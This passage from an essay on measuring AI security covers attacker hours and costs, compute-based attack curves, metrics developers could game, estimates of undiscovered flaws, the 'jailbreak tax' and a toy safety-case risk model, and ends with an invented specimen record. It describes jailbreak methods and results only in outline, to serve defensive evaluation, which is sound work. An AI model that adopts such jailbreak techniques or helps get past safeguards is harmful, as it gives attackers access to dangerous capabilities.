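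Chance makes both facts harder to establish. If attackers are equally likely to succeed in every hour, then with 20 successful searches on each system, a measured doubling could reflect a true increase of anywhere from 1.1 to 3.8 times, approximately. Testers would need about 150 successful searches in each year to show that the fall from 10 hours to 8 wasn't due to chance. A developer can therefore detect a doubling in its defence long before anyone can detect that users are slightly worse off. It should publish the range along with the average.

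The old system is also an imperfect reference. Attackers may have spent a year reading about jailbreaks for it, so the time they need to break it could have fallen from 10 hours to 4 partly because they know it better, rather than because their tools improved. The new defence would then look better than it is. Testers could check for this by keeping a second old version that the developer never released. A developer could also cheat by choosing an unusually weak release for comparison, so it should name the reference system in advance. Once attackers can break that system in minutes, testers will need a newer one, and they should test both in the same round so that results from before and after the switch can be compared.

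MLCommons divides each model's rate of unsafe answers by that of a reference model tested at the same time, partly to cancel out mistakes that the judge makes on every model. The reference is whichever of the smaller models does second-best on plain requests, so it could change when a later edition tests different models. MLCommons would have to keep the same reference to track security over time.

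### Measuring the attacker's costs

Because automated attacks take little human time, testers should record the computing power and money used as well as the hours. Irregular's *When Success Rates Mislead* argues that cost matters in tests of what AI can do, because the danger changes if a cyberattack that used to cost $100,000 now costs $1,000. The cost of a jailbreak matters for the same reason.

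AInauten's *Show HN* describes a benchmark that measures how much an automated attacker must spend on AI usage to break an agent. The average was $10.21 for an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5 and $1.15 for the next-best of six cheap models. Such figures can change for reasons unrelated to security. If the company that supplies the attacker's model halves its prices, every agent becomes half as expensive to break. A developer can also inflate the cost by hiring weak attackers or telling them little about the system. If the attackers find nothing, the reported minimum cost to break the system depends on how much they spent, as with FAR.AI's figure of $14,200.

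In *Risk Under Pressure*, Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026) measured an attacker's effort in computation, which doesn't depend on prices. They allowed up to ten attempts per harmful request. For each number of attempts, they plotted the average computation used so far against the share of requests on which the attack had succeeded. The curve shows how the success rate rises with computation, and a developer can read off how much computation an attacker needs to reach a 50% success rate.

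They used this method to compare Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, with a version given extra safety training. The table shows amounts of computation in trillions of calculations.

| Attack method | Success rate, original | Success rate, extra training | Cost of reaching 50%, original | Cost of reaching 50%, extra training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ready-made templates | 86% | 83% | 21.2 | 24.5 |
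| Another model rewrites the request | 98% | 75% | 31.3 | 44.8 |
| Search using the model's parameters | 36% | 67% | Never reached | 189.0 |

The extra training helped against rewriting, made little difference against templates and made the model much easier to break by search. Ehghaghi and colleagues suggest that this is because the training used attacks in ordinary language, whereas the search finds strange strings of text. A developer could report success, failure or almost no change by choosing which attack method to report, and could also choose a convenient budget. Against rewriting, the original model was harder to break at low budgets, and the retrained one was harder to break only at higher budgets. Publishing the whole curve for each method prevents this selective reporting.

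Computation is a flawed measure of the attacker's effort, however, because it includes the computation used to run the target model. The search attack needed 20 times as much computation to reach 50% on a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters as on one with 0.5 billion. But the larger model is about 15 times the size, so each step of the attack uses roughly 15 times as much computation. Most of the increase would have occurred even if the attack had needed the same number of steps on both models. A developer could therefore improve its score just by using a bigger model, although an attacker who uses the developer's online service pays the listed price rather than the cost of the computation. Ehghaghi and colleagues also tested only small models and no adaptive attacks, so their curves are more useful as a method than as evidence about leading systems.

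### Scores that are easy to game

MLCommons' main measure, the Resilience Gap, is how many percentage points jailbreaks add to the share of unsafe answers. *Announcing a New Standard for AI Security Measurement* introduced the measure and reported that 35 of 39 text models got a lower safety grade under attack.

The gap can be misleading on its own, as Maple and colleagues' later results show. Attacks raised the share of unsafe answers on violent crime from 1.56% to 16.67%, a gap of 15.11 points, but lowered the share on sexual content from 20.31% to 17.67%, a gap of −2.64 points. The gap makes the models look far more resilient on sexual content, even though they gave slightly more unsafe answers there under attack. A developer could even shrink its gap by making the model less safe on plain requests, so developers should publish both rates.

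A developer can also lower the gap by training the model to refuse anything that looks like a jailbreak. Maple and colleagues list this as one possible reason why three of the eight models had negative gaps, along with models misunderstanding the disguised requests and the judge misreading the answers. Such refusals may do little harm, since few honest users disguise their requests, but they won't stop a new attack that looks like ordinary text. To find out how much a model relies on them, testers can disguise harmless requests in the same way and count the refusals.

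The recurrence rate is the share of fixed attacks that work again on a later release. If 10 of 500 do, the rate is 2%. A developer could halve that rate by adding 500 trivial rewordings that all fail, but counting families of attacks instead of individual prompts makes this harder. A developer could also lower the rate by classifying a returning attack as a new one. Having an outsider classify the attacks prevents this.

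Time to fix should run from the first report until someone other than the repair team confirms that the attack and its variants no longer work. Perplexity's two-day fix for the Comet browser would not have met this standard. A developer can shorten its average time to fix by rejecting difficult reports, leaving unfixed flaws out of the calculation, or blocking only the exact wording of the reported attack.

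Clymer and colleagues propose a way to measure how much patching helps. When an attacker on the test team finds a jailbreak, the developer creates several variations and gives each to a different attacker. The testers then record how many harmful requests each attacker can complete before a patch stops the jailbreak. Testers learn more from each discovery this way, which is useful when a system is so well defended that they rarely find a jailbreak.

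### Estimating the flaws nobody has found

Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking them, putting them back and seeing how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. Testers could do something similar with flaws. Suppose one team finds 40 flaws and another, working separately, finds 30, of which 12 are the same. The second team found 12 of the first team's 40, or 30%. If it also found 30% of all flaws, there are 100 in total:

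40 × 30 / 12 = 100.

Together the teams found 58 different flaws, which leaves about 42 undiscovered.

This works only if every flaw is equally easy to find. Suppose a system has 50 easy flaws and 1,000 hard ones, and each team has an 80% chance of finding any given easy flaw and a 1% chance of finding any given hard one. Each team will find about 50 flaws, and about 32 of these will be found by both teams, nearly all of them easy. The formula then gives a total of 78 flaws. The teams found 68 between them, so about ten seem to remain, but the true number is about 982.

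Testers will usually underestimate the number of remaining flaws for this reason, so their estimate is best treated as a rough minimum. The estimate also falls if both teams use the same tools or read the same advice, because they then find more of the same flaws. A developer that wanted a low estimate could hire two similar teams. With jailbreaks, testers also have the problem of deciding whether two attacks exploit the same flaw.

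Testers can miss some flaws even when they use the right prompt, because an answer's risk can depend on how it begins. *Rethinking LLM Jailbreak Evaluation* (2026) selected prompts for which up to 100 sampled answers with one particular opening all seemed safe, then tested other openings. For 34.5% to 68.1% of these prompts, depending on the model, at least one other opening led to a harmful answer at least half the time. Some of these openings may be very rare in normal use, but an attacker who can steer the model towards one has found a flaw that the first set of answers didn't reveal.

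### What attackers gain and other users lose

The danger of a successful jailbreak depends on how useful the answers are. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, found a way to measure this without having to judge instructions for building weapons. They took questions with known answers, such as maths problems, and made models refuse them. They then jailbroke the models and checked the answers. The jailbreak tax is the share of the model's normal accuracy that is lost:

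(normal accuracy − accuracy after the jailbreak) / normal accuracy.

The tax varied widely between jailbreaks. Llama 3.1 70B normally solved 94% of a set of school maths problems. It lost about 91% of that accuracy under a jailbreak in which another model kept rewriting the request, but very little under one that filled the prompt with examples of the model answering such questions. Nikolić and colleagues also tested a smaller and a much larger Llama model, and found that the tax was no lower for more capable models.

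More recent evidence contradicts that last finding. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 28 jailbreaks on Anthropic's models, most of them developed by experienced testers. Haiku 4.5, the weakest model, lost an average of 33.1% of its accuracy on biology questions, while Opus 4.6 lost 7.7% with no limit on its reasoning. One reason is that stronger models can decode complicated ciphers that weaker ones can't. The two studies also used different attacks, and Zhu and colleagues counted only the best of ten ways of asking each set of questions, which makes the loss of accuracy look smaller.

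Jailbreaks still make even the stronger model less capable. The loss was larger on questions that needed more reasoning, and it averaged 40% in a preliminary test of a longer task that the model carried out as an agent. But an attacker can choose the method that reduces capability least. One automated attack got 92% to 100% of a set of harmful biology requests past Anthropic's filters while reducing the models' accuracy by less than 5%. Zhu and colleagues advise developers not to assume that jailbreaks make a model much less capable.

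A series of break times doesn't show how useful each jailbroken model is to an attacker. Suppose an old model answers 60% of dangerous technical questions correctly and loses a third of that accuracy when jailbroken, leaving 40%. A new model answers 80% correctly and loses only 8% of that accuracy, leaving about 74%. If both take eight hours to jailbreak, an attacker gets almost twice as many correct answers from the new model for the same work. Developers should therefore report accuracy after a jailbreak alongside the time it takes to find one.

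Testers who track a system's security should also report how many harmless requests it refuses. They can measure these refusals on a fixed set of harmless questions and on real traffic. The fixed set should include questions close to the forbidden topics, because almost any model will answer harmless questions that are far from them. Testers also need to count requests that the system passes to a weaker model, because a developer could otherwise reduce refusals by rerouting requests without serving users any better.

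If a new release is harder to break but refuses more harmless requests, testers can loosen its filter until it refuses as many as the old release did, then attack it again. Any remaining gain in security comes from a better defence rather than a stricter filter.

### Turning attacker hours into a risk estimate

Even a developer that knows its system's exact cost to break must still decide whether that cost is high enough. One way to decide is to build a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The AI Security Institute's *Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems* sets out a five-step plan for gathering the evidence. Clymer and colleagues, some of whom work at the institute, follow the plan for an imaginary developer. The developer states which attackers and harms it wants to stop, describes its safeguards,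 tests them, keeps testing after release, and combines the results into an argument that risk stays below a set limit.

Their attackers are individuals with little expertise and less than $30,000 who spend weeks or months trying to cause a large-scale disaster. Testers first measure how long it takes to get answers to a realistic set of harmful requests, with extra time added for banned accounts. The developer then estimates the expected harm per year as

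a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt,

where a is the number of attempts per year, D is the damage from a successful one, p(t) is the chance of success after spending time t, and f(t) describes how long attackers are willing to keep trying. Safeguards reduce the risk by adding time. If an attacker would have reached a 2% chance of success after 30 days, and getting past the safeguards takes another 60, the same chance now takes 90 days and fewer people will persist.

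In a simplified example with invented numbers, people make 100 attempts a year. Those who keep going long enough have a 2% chance of success, and each success does $100 million of damage.

| Situation | Days needed | Attempts that last that long | Expected harm per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant not released | 180 | 1% | $2 million |
| Assistant without safeguards | 30 | 40% | $80 million |
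| Assistant with safeguards | 90 | 5% | $10 million |

With safeguards, the assistant adds $8 million a year to the existing risk. If the developer's limit is $10 million, the assistant passes.

The weakest step is using the number of days an attack takes to estimate how many attackers would persist. Testers can measure the extra 60 days, but the share of attackers who would persist for 90 days comes from a survey of experts, who have very few real cases to go on. In this example, the experts estimate 5%, and the safety case fails if the share is above 6%. Nobody can estimate the share that precisely. Doubling the testing budget wouldn't help, because the uncertainty is about the attackers, not the safeguards. The developer should therefore publish the share at which its safety case fails, so that readers can judge how much room for error there is.

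The 60 days can also disappear overnight if someone publishes a universal jailbreak, and the risk then climbs towards $80 million a year. Clymer and colleagues would have the developer keep testing after release, buy jailbreaks on black markets and fix any dangerous weakness within a month. In their simulation, risk took three months to cross the limit after a universal jailbreak appeared, because attackers still needed time to use it. This defence works only against slow attacks, and Clymer and colleagues leave open how to prevent harms that take a few days or a few requests.

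Measuring only the risk that the assistant adds can also mislead, because that figure can fall when nobody is any safer. Suppose a rival releases an unprotected model, and the risk without the developer's assistant rises from $2 million to $7 million. If the total risk with the assistant stays at $10 million, the risk the assistant adds falls from $8 million to $3 million. The developer should report the total as well.

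Clymer and colleagues call their calculation a "toy model" but think an uncertain model is generally more useful than none. That seems right as long as people don't treat the calculation's output as a measurement. Its main benefit is that developers have to state the assumptions behind their decisions, which they don't have to do when they list attack success rates.

### A specimen record

Everything in this record is invented. It covers jailbreaks of one assistant over three yearly releases. The developer would need a separate record for prompt injection. Each figure for attacker hours comes from 20 successful searches.

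| Measure | Release 1 | Release 2 | Release 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed attacks that worked again | – | 6 of 200 | 1 of 350 |
| Hidden variants that worked | 24% | 15% | 12% |
| Same hidden variants, previous release | – | 27% | 17% |
| Attacker hours per success | 10 | 8 | 12 |
| Same attackers, release 1 | 10 | 4 | 3 |
| Attacker hours with the filter set to refuse 3% of harmless requests | 10 | 8 | 9 |
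| Harmless requests refused, as released | 3% | 3% | 6% |
| Dangerous-topic test questions answered correctly after a jailbreak | 40% | 55% | 74% |
| Median days to a confirmed fix, counting unfixed flaws | 40 | 25 | 28 |
| Undiscovered flaws, rough minimum | 42 | 33 | 16 |
| Changes to the tests | – | None | New judge, which also rescored the earlier answers |

The same attackers took four times as long to break release 3 as release 1, a difference too large to put down to luck. Part of the gain came from a stricter filter, because when testers matched the two releases' refusal rates, release 3 took only three times as long to break. Release 1 took 10 hours to break when it was new and release 3 took 12, a difference small enough to be chance. A successful jailbreak also now gives the attacker nearly twice as many correct answers. From these results, the developer can fairly claim that its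 defences improved, but not that the risk to the public fell.
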